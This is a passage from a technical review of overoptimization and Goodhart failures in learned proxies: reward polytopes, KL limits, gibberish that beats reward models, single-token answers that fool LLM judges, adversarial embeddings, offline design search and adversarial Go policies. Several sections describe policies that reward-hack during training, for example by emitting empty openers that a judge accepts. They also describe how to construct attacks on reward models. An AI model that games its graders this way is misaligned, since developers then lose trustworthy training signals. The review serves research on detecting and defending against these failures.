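In the linear example with no penalty, the true value rises all the way as the optimizer moves straight from the centre of the ball toward u + e. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) explain how the true value can also rise and then fall when the proxy is linear. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose actions that earn a high reward, and a *policy* is its rule for choosing them. Each policy corresponds to a list of how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The possible lists fill a shape with flat walls, called a polytope, and the total reward is a linear function of the list.

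In a simple example, the true reward on a flat field rises toward the east and the proxy rises toward the northeast. An optimizer that starts in the middle moves northeast and gains 0.71 units of true reward per metre. It then reaches a straight wall that runs 30 degrees west of north. The proxy still rises by 0.26 per metre along the wall, so the optimizer follows it. Because this path leads partly west, each metre now loses 0.5 units of true reward. This happens in only two dimensions, and the proxy is no less accurate after the turn than before it.

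Whether the true reward falls depends on the angle of the wall and the angle between the true and proxy rewards. As the optimizer continues, it hits more walls, and the proxy rises less steeply after each turn, so the true reward is more likely to fall later in the search.

Karwowski and colleagues tested 30,400 combinations of small simulated environments and proxies, and found a drop in true reward in 19.3% of them. Drops tended to be larger when the angle between proxy and true reward was larger (a correlation of 0.29). The number of situations in an environment had no significant effect, and having more actions was associated with very slightly smaller drops. Adding situations or actions increases the dimension of the polytope, so this is direct evidence against dimension as the cause, though it doesn't cover every case. The researchers made each proxy by blending the true reward with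 a second random reward, so the angle depended mainly on the blend. This resembles the linear example with a fixed total error, where extra dimensions make no difference.

They also derive a rule for when to stop. If the angle between the true reward and the proxy is at most θ, optimization should end once the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its steepest possible gain. Optimizing past that point would lower some reward within angle θ of the proxy. In the field, with θ = 45 degrees, the rule stops the optimizer at the wall. The rule prevented every drop in true reward in their experiments, but it gave up an average of 10% to 44% of that reward, depending on the environment. It also requires a reliable estimate of θ.

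### How far the search may go

All of these failures can occur when the ambient dimension is low. Extra dimensions do harm if they increase the total error along directions the optimizer can reach, make extreme errors more common, or let the search go farther. Developers can often control how far the search goes, even when they know little about the errors.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove how much improvement is certain for a given distance. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true value under the baseline, and let G be the gain in proxy score after optimization, in standard deviations. The gain in true value, also in standard deviations, is at least

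(1/r) · (G − √((1 − r²)χ²)).

Here χ² is another measure of distance, equal to the average, over the optimized outputs, of how many times likelier each has become, minus 1. If r is 0.95 and the scores follow a normal distribution, picking at random from the top 10% by proxy score gives G = 1.75 and χ² = 9, which guarantees a gain of 0.86. For the top 1%, G is 2.67 and χ² is 99, and no gain is guaranteed. In the linear example with data in ten directions, the proxy's maximum lies outside those directions when d is above 10. The baseline never produces such an input, so χ² is infinite and a correlation of 0.95 does not guarantee any gain.

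The effect of limiting a policy's distance from a baseline also depends on how developers measure that distance. In a simulation of insulin treatment, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a policy on a proxy that gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. Slightly lowering each dose changes the policy's actions only a little, but the patient's glucose can drift far outside the healthy range. With no limit, the policy's true score was about −599,000, compared with −73,000 for the baseline. The best limit on changes in actions raised it only to about −73,000, while a limit that also covered the situations the policy reached raised it to about −48,000.

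In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a very capable optimizer in a complex environment needs such a limit, because no practical proxy would be accurate enough. They prove that a proxy which is safe to maximize fully must carry at least D/p bits of information about the true value. Here D is larger when good outcomes are rarer, and p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that an optimizer could bring about any one outcome. The designer does not know in advance which outcomes will be attainable, so the proxy has to identify roughly 1/p good outcomes to be sure of including an attainable one. If p is one in a billion and D is a few bits, the proxy needs billions of bits.

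The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this by grouping outcomes of equal value, but they still treat the groups as unrelated. The linear example is at the opposite extreme, since 10,000 weights fix the value of every possible input. Reducing the total error there from 10 to 0.32 takes only about five more bits per weight. Human values are presumably somewhere between these extremes, so the size of the bound in practice is very uncertain.

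Marklund and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result for proxies that carry little information. If the policies that look best without any information differ in true value, then any nonzero amount of information is enough for some proxy to improve on them, provided the optimizer stays close enough to those policies.

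## Reward models and judges that score text

A text is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token comes from a fixed vocabulary, which usually has between 50,000 and a few hundred thousand entries. A vocabulary of 50,000 allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different texts of 100 tokens.

A language model first converts each token into an *embedding*, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The dimension of a text therefore depends on whether we count tokens or embedding coordinates. If each embedding has 2,048 coordinates, 100 tokens become 204,800 numbers. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, someone who can only type text can reach just 50,000 points in each token's 2,048-dimensional space. Choosing a token conveys about 16 bits, while 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each can hold 32,768 bits.

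Text also has no natural small perturbation, because even the smallest edit changes a whole token. A reader can see that change, and it may reverse the meaning. The theorems about faint changes spread over thousands of coordinates therefore apply much better to embeddings than to the text a person or language model can write.

Chattopadhyay, Goswami and Chattopadhyay (2024) did vary embedding size, in *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers*. They found that adversarial texts made against one classifier worked well only on classifiers with the same embedding size, and they propose combining classifiers with different embedding sizes as a defence. Their result is about whether attacks transfer between models, so it doesn't show that larger embeddings make a classifier easier to fool.

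### How much output an attacker can control

*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) comes closest to a law relating dimension to adversarial vulnerability in language models. Fort hypothesizes that attacks succeed because the attacker controls more dimensions of the input than the output has. Image classifiers are a poor test of this because they have thousands of inputs and few classes. With a language model, an experimenter can vary both the input and output dimensions.

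Fort took a random piece of text and added a freely chosen vector to the embeddings of its first *a* tokens. An algorithm adjusted that vector over 300 steps to make the model continue the text with a particular random sequence of tokens. The longest sequence that Fort could force half the time grew in proportion to *a*. This table gives its length for a single attacked embedding:

| Model | Coordinates per embedding | Output tokens controlled | Coordinates per output token |
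|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 512 | 24 | 21 |
| Pythia 160M | 768 | 36 | 21 |
| Pythia 410M | 1,024 | 70 | 15 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 16 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 2,560 | 105 | 24 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78 | 26 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 43 | 48 |

Within the Pythia family the last column is fairly steady, though the attacker had less control over the largest model than over the one before it. Pythia 1.4B and Phi-1 have equally large embeddings but differ threefold in that column, so dimension is not the only factor. Fort's test within a single model gives cleaner evidence. When the attacker could change only a random fraction of the coordinates, the controllable length shrank by the same fraction.

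Replacing tokens is a far weaker attack than changing embeddings. On the smallest Pythia model, Fort needed to replace about eight input tokens to force one output token, which makes a token about 200 times less powerful than an embedding that can be changed freely. Counting bits predicts a ratio of about 500, which is reasonably close for such a crude theory.

The number of coordinates per token varies, however. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) optimized single input vectors so that a language model could reproduce a whole text of up to 1,568 tokens from each. It links a vector's capacity to how predictable the text is, whereas Fort's targets were random tokens.

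Fort's count of dimensions measures how much control an input gives over an output, but it can't show whether a reward model is wrong. A 16-bit score holds about as much information as one token, so by Fort's ratio an attacker could set it to any value by choosing about eight tokens. But a perfect scorer would have the same surplus of inputs over outputs, and anyone could raise its score by writing a better answer. A scorer is wrong only if the input controls the score through something other than quality.

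### Overoptimization curves

The standard measurements of overoptimization in text come from Gao and colleagues, who used models of the GPT-3 generation. A reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced human judges and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized against a proxy and tracked how the 6-billion-parameter model scored the resulting answers.

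Write s for the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model. The gain in trusted score closely followed one of two formulas:

- s(α − βs) for best-of-N
- s(α − β ln s) for reinforcement learning

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. By these formulas, best-of-N has lost all its gains when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak, and reinforcement learning has lost them at about seven times. The researchers chose the first formula from experiments with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

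Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Making the *optimized* language model five times larger changed little, and the trusted score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The study did not vary the input dimension, since all the proxies read the same kind of prompts and answers. Larger models in this family also have larger embeddings, so internal dimension rose while overoptimization fell. This is only mild evidence against a simple link between dimension and overoptimization, because the larger models were also more capable in other ways.

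The newest scaling law has no place for input dimension either. Aouad and colleagues model the true values of different answers as independent draws from a normal distribution, so the answers have no coordinates at all. If M is the number of comparisons and K the allowed KL divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K).

Developers should therefore let K grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, because a smaller K wastes information and a larger one risks overoptimization. In the theory, even increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 40%.

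The test of this formula used a trusted scorer with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best trusted score as M grew. But for the smallest proxy, a plain ln M fitted about as well, so the square root in the formula is less certain than the slow growth of the score.

### Gibberish that beats good answers

These experiments select among fluent answers or start from a fluent model. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, removed that restriction. They used reinforcement learning to search for high-scoring text of any kind, with no penalty for leaving normal language. Their main target was a reward model with 8 billion parameters that had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark. The search came in two variants:

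| Text | Average score | Share that beat the GPT-5 answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | 17.5 | |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% |
| Gibberish, first variant | 33.6 | 97.6% |
| Gibberish, second variant | 43.8 | 100% |

The winning texts were repeated fragments of code and of several languages, and contained no answer. A second reward model from another family failed in the same way but by a smaller margin.

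The random tokens rule out the explanation that the reward model generally gives strange input high scores. They show much less about how many bad inputs exist. None of the 800 random sequences beat the GPT-5 answer, so the share that would is probably below 0.4%. But there are more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ sequences of that length (2,048 tokens), so even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ scored high, there would be more than 10⁹⁰⁰⁰ of them.

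High-scoring inputs can be rare and still be close to most random sequences. If one in a million random sequences of 2,048 tokens scores high, the concentration bound for independent symbols implies that changing 188 tokens is enough to turn 99% of random sequences into high-scoring ones. If only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ scores high, the bound rises to about 1,600 tokens, which is most of the text. Both results apply only to random sequences.

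The search depended on having some high-scoring samples to start from. In the second variant, text from the untrained search model scored −18.2 on average, far worse than random tokens, but 9 of 800 samples already scored higher than the GPT-5 answer, and reinforcement learning could build on those.

Zhang and colleagues also scored shortened versions of the first variant's texts. Every version of up to 1,792 tokens scored below the GPT-5 average, but the score jumped from about 7 at 1,792 tokens to over 30 at 2,048. The search only received scores for complete texts, so it did not optimize the shortened ones. The jump therefore doesn't show that the failure needs many dimensions. Finding out whether longer texts are easier to exploit would require repeating the search with different length limits.

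### Graders of reasoning steps

A different study did vary the number of tokens under the attacker's control. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, examined *process reward models*, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. They added a few optimized tokens to flawed solutions of competition mathematics problems, then tried the same tokens on eight solutions to new problems. The table gives the average score on the new problems, on a scale from 0 to 1:

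| Tokens added | Skywork 1.5B | Skywork 7B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| 50 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

The smallest scorer gave much higher scores when the attacker could freely choose more tokens, as a dimensional account predicts. A single freely chosen embedding also raised its scores substantially, while a single real token had little effect, which fits Fort's comparison. The two larger scorers' scores barely changed, which may be due to a weak search as much as to the scorers' robustness.

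The next experiment suggests that this caution is right. The researchers trained a small language model by reinforcement learning, with a process reward model as its only source of reward. When the reward came from the Qwen scorer, which had resisted the attack with 100 free tokens, the model reached a perfect score within 100 steps but solved none of the problems. It had learned to give the same reply every time, a short sentence in ordinary English announcing that it would solve the problem step by step. The reply scored well because this scorer looks for mistakes and the sentence contains none.

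When a model was trained against the smaller Skywork scorer, its score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while its accuracy never passed 4%. To see what the scorer was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues had another model rephrase the solutions without changing the mathematics. On new problems, rephrasing lowered the average score from 0.64 to 0.47. The average before training was 0.25, so style accounted for 43% of the gain. Rephrasing ordinary solutions had almost no effect on the larger Skywork scorer, with an average change of −0.02. If the smaller scorer is similar, a test on ordinary text would have missed the weakness exposed by optimization.

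### Judges fooled by a single character

Developers also use general language models as judges. Often the judge reads a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and replies yes or no. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) describes a flaw in this method, discovered when a training run collapsed. The model being trained had stopped solving problems and was writing only openers such as "Solution", which the judge accepted as correct.

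They then tested ten such empty answers on many judges. On one set of general questions, Llama 3 70B accepted a single colon as a correct answer 77% of the time. Qwen2.5 72B accepted "Thought process:" on 67% of the questions and GPT-4o on 29%, but Claude 4 did so on only 0.5%. Larger judges were often easier to fool than smaller ones.

Newer judges vary just as much. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reports that Qwen3.6-35B accepted a lone opening brace on 85% of mathematics problems but accepted hardly any other empty answers. Qwen3.8-27B accepted none of the 14 test strings more than 1.5% of the time.

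These failures probably occur because the judges' training gave them little evidence about how to treat empty answers. The number of input dimensions does not easily explain them, since a one-token answer is a single choice from a vocabulary, and a developer could test every possible one in an afternoon. Such a gap in the training data is the text version of an unconstrained direction, and it can occur in a small space as well as a large one.

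Lyu and colleagues also asked which flaw a model will exploit first. They multiplied how often the untrained model produces a pattern by how often the judge accepts it, and called the product *exposure*. The model learned to exploit a flaw in 12 of their 36 main training runs, and the first flaw it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. The flaw that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs. Exploitation began only when a pattern earned at least about two rewards per training step of 256 answers. A pattern would just reach that level if it made up 1% of answers and the judge accepted it three times in four.

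Before the researchers intervened, only 19 of the model's 174,760 ordinary answers matched any of the 14 patterns, so they had to add the patterns to its earlier training data. This limits what the experiment shows about natural training, but it separates two points that tend to be merged in the argument from dimension: an input space can be full of errors that an optimizer never samples, and a single error can ruin a training run if the model already occasionally produces answers that trigger it.

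### Length and other readable features

Many of the best-known failures of text scorers involve an easily measured feature. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists length, formatting, stock phrases and emojis. Length shows that such a failure can occur along a single dimension. Suppose the training answers run from 50 to 300 words and the longer ones are better, so the reward model learns to add points for every word. If quality peaks at 400 words, an optimizer that keeps adding words will pass the peak and make the answers worse.

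Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example of how a proxy fails outside its training data, and they saw optimized models write very long answers where a short one would have been better. They suspect that failures of this type cause most of the fall in their curves.

In this literature, "high-dimensional" often has a different meaning. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that reward hacking happens because developers compress high-dimensional human values, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, into a single score. These dimensions describe what people want and are unrelated to the number of tokens. The survey's true objective is also a single number, so a single score can be right. The damage comes from leaving out some of the things the score should depend on.

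Dimension may still matter after a repair, because a rich input has many features that a scorer could overrate, and fixing one leaves the others. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that a model had exploited, the first exploitation came only 10 or 20 training steps later, through a different pattern. They tested this in only two runs, with patterns they had planted themselves. If the number of usable flaws grows with the richness of the input, repairing them one at a time will take longer for essays than for yes-or-no answers.

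### Penalties, ensembles and retraining

In Gao's experiments, the trusted score at any given KL divergence was the same with the KL penalty as without it. The penalty only made training stop sooner, which developers could do themselves.

How well a KL limit protects a scorer depends on the type of failure. It should work well against long gibberish. Suppose the original model would give each token of a 2,048-token string a probability of about 37%, which is generous. Always producing that string would mean a KL divergence of 2,048, while choosing the best of 60,000 answers amounts to about 10. Producing it 1% of the time would still cost about 20 and raise the average score by only about 0.3. (The proof that the penalty can fail needs errors with much heavier tails than this.)

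A KL limit is much weaker against short empty answers, because the original model already gives them occasionally. At the natural rate that Lyu and colleagues measured, a model could switch entirely to such answers with a KL divergence of about 9. Any limit loose enough to allow best-of-60,000 sampling would also allow this switch.

Ensembles combine several scorers, for example by taking the lowest score. Aouad and colleagues cite experiments in which ensembles reduced overoptimization, including work by Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that they did not eliminate it. An ensemble helps only where its members disagree. Zhao and colleagues found that a majority vote over repeated judgements did not reliably protect a judge, which makes sense because the votes all come from the same model.

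The most effective remedy in these studies is to train the scorer on the outputs that fool it. Zhao and colleagues cut 20,000 answers down to their first sentence, labelled them all as incorrect, and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. The two retrained judges accepted almost none of the ten empty answers, although those exact strings were not in the new data. The larger judge still accepted a comma 5% of the time on one set of questions. Agreement with human judgements stayed high.

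It should be easy to stop a judge from accepting answers without content, because a few thousand examples can teach it that they are wrong. Errors in fluent text are harder to remove. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) reports that retraining a judge cut the average number of wrong answers it accepted during a training run from 655 to 42. The wrong answers accepted by the original judge included gibberish and blank replies. Those that the retrained judge still accepted were coherent mathematics containing a mistake, which a human grader might also miss.

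Developers can also repeat the retraining as the model changes. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same amount of optimization into k rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, adds βs ln k to the trusted score. Four rounds would add about 1.4βs. They extrapolated this estimate from their formula and did not test it. Researchers dispute whether any number of rounds would be enough.

Fresh human labels for every round are expensive, so Huang and colleagues update only a small part of the reward model, using the internal states of the language model being trained. This raised their model's win rate on a standard chat benchmark by 5 to 8 percentage points. But the update trains the reward model to widen the gap between the answers it already scores highest and lowest. It uses no new human judgements, so if the top answer is gibberish, the update would strengthen the error.

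## Learned scorers of images and engineering designs

Two image classifiers can have the same design, training photographs and input size of 150,528 numbers, yet produce very different images when an algorithm maximizes their scores. Salvatore and colleagues started from static and searched for images that a standard ResNet-50 would classify confidently, but the results still looked like static. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, maximized the scores of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and got recognizable objects.

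Santurkar and colleagues made a picture of a given class by first fitting a normal distribution to the photographs of that class and drawing a random image from it. This starting image has roughly the colours and smoothness of the photographs but no clear object. They then used an algorithm to change its pixels to raise the network's score for the class, within a limit on the total distance moved. Earlier researchers had needed extra rules or a second network to get realistic images from a standard classifier.

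Ambient dimension can't be the only cause of failure here, because it is the same for both networks. A linear model shows what adversarial training changes. If the score is w·x, the worst perturbation of length ε changes it by ε|w|, where |w| is the length of the weight vector, so adversarial training penalizes long weight vectors. A weight along a direction in which real photographs don't vary adds length but never helps to classify them. Ordinary training leaves such a weight at its random starting value, while adversarial training shrinks it toward zero. A search that follows w then changes the image only in ways that real photographs vary. A larger input still has more directions in which ordinary training leaves the weights unset, so dimension may contribute to the problem even though adversarial training can largely remove it.

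The two experiments also used different starting images, which probably explains part of the contrast. When Salvatore and colleagues started from static, even the most robust networks produced recognizable images for only a few classes. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) makes a fairer comparison. It uses either a robust or a standard classifier to steer an image generator, with the same random seed and class for both. The robust classifier led to better images.

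Accuracy on real photographs is a poor guide to which classifier is safer to maximize. The robust network that produced the ImageNet pictures classified only 45% of test photographs correctly, while a standard ResNet-50 gets about 76%. CLIP performs well on many kinds of photograph. It typically gives a real photograph a similarity of about 0.3 with a vague but fitting caption, but the static that Salvatore and colleagues found reached 0.6.

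Robust classifiers also make errors. Santurkar and colleagues trained one to tell horses from zebras, but it could not meaningfully translate images of one animal into the other, apparently because it had learned to rely on an easier cue, such as the background. Backgrounds vary a lot in real photographs, so relying on them is not an error along an unconstrained direction, and penalizing sensitivity to small changes would not remove it.

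Their evaluation also illustrates how a learned proxy can overrate optimized images. The Inception Score uses a separate classifier to judge generated pictures, and is higher when the classifications are confident and varied. On ImageNet, the robust network's pictures scored 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, a leading generator at the time, and 332 for real photographs. But they did much worse than BigGAN on a second measure, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (36.0 against 7.4, where lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues suggest that their pictures are in effect adversarial examples that also raise the confidence of the classifier used for the Inception Score.

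### Image generators tuned to a scorer

Developers who want higher-scoring pictures usually optimize an image generator rather than the pixels. A diffusion model, the most common type, starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture that fits a text prompt remains. Developers can adjust the generator's weights by reinforcement learning, or keep the weights fixed and search for starting noise that yields a high score. The scorer may predict human preferences, how attractive a picture is, or how well it fits the prompt.

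Both methods can lead to overoptimization, but the resulting images don't look like static. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines preference scorers and prompt-matching scorers separately and reports that the main failure is the same across scorers. The tuned generators drift toward pictures with visible artifacts. Combining several scorers helped only partly, as with the ensembles of text scorers. Adding a small scorer that penalizes artifacts, trained on a small set of chosen examples, made the pictures significantly more realistic. *PAST* (2026) includes distorted structures, lost detail and uniform patterns among the symptoms of overoptimization, and describes the problem as unresolved.

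Tuning the generator's weights can also shift its images away from those on which the scorer is reliable. *GARDO* (2025) attributes overoptimization to this shift and notes that earlier work used a KL penalty to limit it. As with text, this penalty gives little protection against flaws that the original generator already produces occasionally.

Searching through the starting noise reduces the number of coordinates, but many remain. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator, the finished picture has 786,432 coordinates and the noise has 16,384. More importantly, most noise leads to something that looks like a picture, so the search has trouble reaching plain static even if the scorer would rate it highly.

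The search can still find errors among the images that remain. In an example from *MIRA* (2025), an existing method took a prompt for an image of a fly and searched the starting noise for a more attractive picture. The picture it found scored high but no longer followed the prompt. The paper's own method produced a better picture with a lower score.

One reason is that optimized noise can differ from random noise. A random vector of 16,384 standard normal numbers almost always has a length between 125 and 131. An optimizer can leave that range, or stay inside it but produce a pattern that random sampling almost never would. In both cases the generator receives an input unlike those it was trained on, and may produce images that are also unlike the scorer's training data.

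Adjusting only a few of a generator's parameters also protects only against the scorer's errors on outputs that those parameters can't produce. For example, a single parameter that controls colour saturation can't produce static, but a scorer can still overrate saturation, just as text scorers overrate length.

### Proposing designs from past measurements

In *offline design optimization*, engineers fit a model to past designs and their measured quality, then search for new designs that the model scores highly, without measuring any during the search. The design might be a protein, a material or the shape of a robot. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reviews the field and lists protein tasks with 28 to 489 positions, each filled by one of 20 amino acids.

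*Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) is the standard comparison and covers ten methods on eight tasks. The simplest method, plain gradient ascent, fits a neural network to the training designs by minimizing squared error. It then takes the 128 best training designs and adjusts each one for 200 steps in the direction that most increases the network's score. A trusted scorer then grades the 128 results. In six tasks the trusted scorer is a simulation, an actual training run or a table of measurements. In the other two, it is another learned model, fitted to more data.

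Many of the alternatives try to stop the model from overrating unfamiliar designs. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, proposed the one that did best in their own tests. It changes how the model is fitted:

1. Take designs from the training set and run 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current model.
2. Adjust the model to lower its average score on the designs that this search reaches, and to raise its average score on the training designs.
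3. At the same time, keep fitting the measured values of the training designs.
4. Repeat throughout training, so that the search always exploits the latest version of the model.

The training loss is

½ · (mean squared error) + α · (average score after the search − average score on the data).

The training procedure adjusts α to keep the second difference below a chosen limit. For designs with continuous variables, the limit is half a standard deviation of the measured values. After training, the final search also takes 50 steps, so it stays in the region where the model was trained to make conservative predictions.

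A linear model again shows how this affects unconstrained directions. If the score is w·x, T steps of size η move every design by ηTw, and lowering the score there pulls every weight toward zero with strength c = αηT. Fitting the data pulls each weight toward its true value u, with a strength equal to the variance λ of the data along that direction. The weight settles at

u · λ / (λ + c).

The model keeps 91% of the true weight if λ is ten times c, 9% if λ is a tenth of c, and none if the data do not vary at all. In the earlier linear example with 10,000 coordinates and data in ten directions, a small c would raise the true value at the proxy's maximum from 0.10 to about 0.95.

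In a linear model, this is the same as an ordinary penalty on large weights, but in a neural network it mainly lowers the scores of designs that the search reaches. Trabucco and colleagues prove that with a large enough α, the model's average score for these designs is no higher than their average true value. The proof assumes that the true value changes smoothly and uses a simplified model of how neural networks learn.

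Conservative training makes the best designs harder to find if they lie in a direction that the training data barely cover, because the formula shrinks a correct weight there just as much as a wrong one.

### Whether failure tracks dimension

The table compares the two methods using scores scaled to 0 for the worst design in each task's full dataset and 1 for the best. The benchmark withholds part of each dataset from training. The table omits the drug task's published medians because they look inconsistent.

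| Task | Variables | Best training design | Plain ascent, best of 128 | Conservative, best of 128 | Plain ascent, median | Conservative, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short DNA sequence | 8 | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Longer DNA sequence | 10 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Drug molecule | 31 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.63 | | |
| Shape of the D'Kitty robot | 56 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
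| Shape of the Ant robot | 60 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Neural network design | 64 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Superconductor | 86 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Controller for a hopping robot | 5,126 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 2.06 | 0.09 | 0.38 |

Plain ascent made good starting designs worse on the Ant robot task, which has 60 variables. Even the best of its 128 results scored about half as much as the best training design. It did well on superconductors, which have 86 variables. On the largest task, its best result about equalled the best training design, but its typical result was nearly worthless. Whether the best or the typical result matters more depends on how many designs the engineers can build and test.

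Across the eight tasks, the rank correlation between the number of variables and plain ascent's gain over the best training design is about −0.2 when the gain is measured by the best of 128 designs. When it is measured by the median, the correlation is −0.5 across seven tasks. Both correlations depend on how we count variables. The drug molecule has 31 positions with 591 options each, and gradient ascent adjusts a number for every option, or about 18,000 numbers in total. If we count this way for all the tasks with discrete choices, both correlations are about −0.6. Larger tasks may well be harder, but with so few tasks, correlations of this size could easily arise by chance.

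The tasks also differ in ways that could explain the results without dimension:

- **The trusted scorer.** The superconductor grader is a random forest, a model that averages measured values from its training data. Its prediction for an impossible material therefore stays within the range of real ones, so it may hide failures. The robot tasks use a physics simulation, in which a badly shaped robot simply performs badly.
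- **Coverage.** For the short DNA sequences, the training set contains half of all possible sequences, so the search has little unfamiliar territory to enter. For the hopping robot, it contains 3,200 controllers. These can vary in at most 3,199 directions, which leaves at least 1,927 of the 5,126 completely unconstrained.
- **Sensitivity.** Turning the base of one of D'Kitty's legs slightly can sharply reduce its performance. A small error by the optimizer costs much more in such a task than in one where quality changes gradually.

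The neural network task is not much evidence either way, because plain ascent got exactly the same score in every run and may not have changed its starting designs. A protein task with 237 positions is a better counterexample to a simple link with dimension. The best designs from plain ascent and conservative training both scored 0.86, compared with 0.79 for the best training protein. Trabucco and colleagues left this task out of the final benchmark because most methods did equally well on it. Its grader is also a learned model.

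Judged by median score, conservative training helped on all three robot tasks, where plain ascent had done the most damage. On the other four tasks it did slightly or clearly worse than plain ascent, as we would expect if it also makes the model underrate some real improvements. The comparison is not quite even, because plain ascent took 200 steps and the conservative search only 50. But when Trabucco and colleagues tracked the true score at each step on two tasks, it rose and then fell under plain ascent and stayed high under the conservative search. *Regulatory DNA sequence Design with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar rise and fall for plain ascent on DNA sequences.

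Trabucco and colleagues say that plain models struggle especially in high-dimensional tasks. The hopping robot task is high-dimensional, but its training set has fewer examples than variables, so the trouble could come from scarce data as much as from dimension. Scarce data can do harm even when there are few variables. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) uses a test function with four variables and finds that the fitted model's slopes become much less accurate as the number of training examples falls. An optimizer follows those slopes, so errors in them lead it the wrong way.

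In *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026) bound how often a fitted model ranks a near-optimal design below a worse one. The bound sums the model's ranking error on the training data, two terms for model flexibility and sample size, and a term for the mismatch between the training designs and the near-optimal ones. They identify the mismatch as the main source of error. They argue that no offline method can avoid being too optimistic if the best designs are too far from the data. The bound has no separate term for the number of variables, although extra variables can make a model more flexible or put the best designs farther from the data.

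No published study seems to vary only the dimension of a design task. Kim and colleagues list many artificial test functions that accept any number of variables, so such a study should be feasible. It would need to vary the dimension once with a fixed number of training examples and once with enough extra examples to keep coverage constant. If plain ascent got worse only in the first case, the cause would be thin coverage of the design space, which engineers can improve by measuring more designs.

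## Learned evaluators of game positions, plans and world states

Programs that play the board game Go rely on a learned proxy whose mistakes are easy to confirm, because the rules determine who won. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 361 points, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, the strongest open-source program, has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from any position. It then searches possible continuations, with the amount of search measured in *visits*. At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

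In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but not read its weights, and could only make legal moves. It trained against early, weak versions of KataGo and then stronger ones. The first adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points.

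The researchers then blocked that trick and trained a second adversary, which found a better one. This adversary lets KataGo form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures it before KataGo reacts to the danger. It won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 72% at 10 million. Training it took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

The adversary is a poor Go player, and amateurs beat it easily. Human experts can also learn the ring strategy and use it to beat several superhuman programs.

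### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. In the first, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games, well under 1%, from positions with rings. In the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which they trained an attacker and a defender in turn. For the third, they built a Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case KataGo's usual design was to blame for the weakness. They then trained new attackers against each defended program:

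| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | A new trick without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
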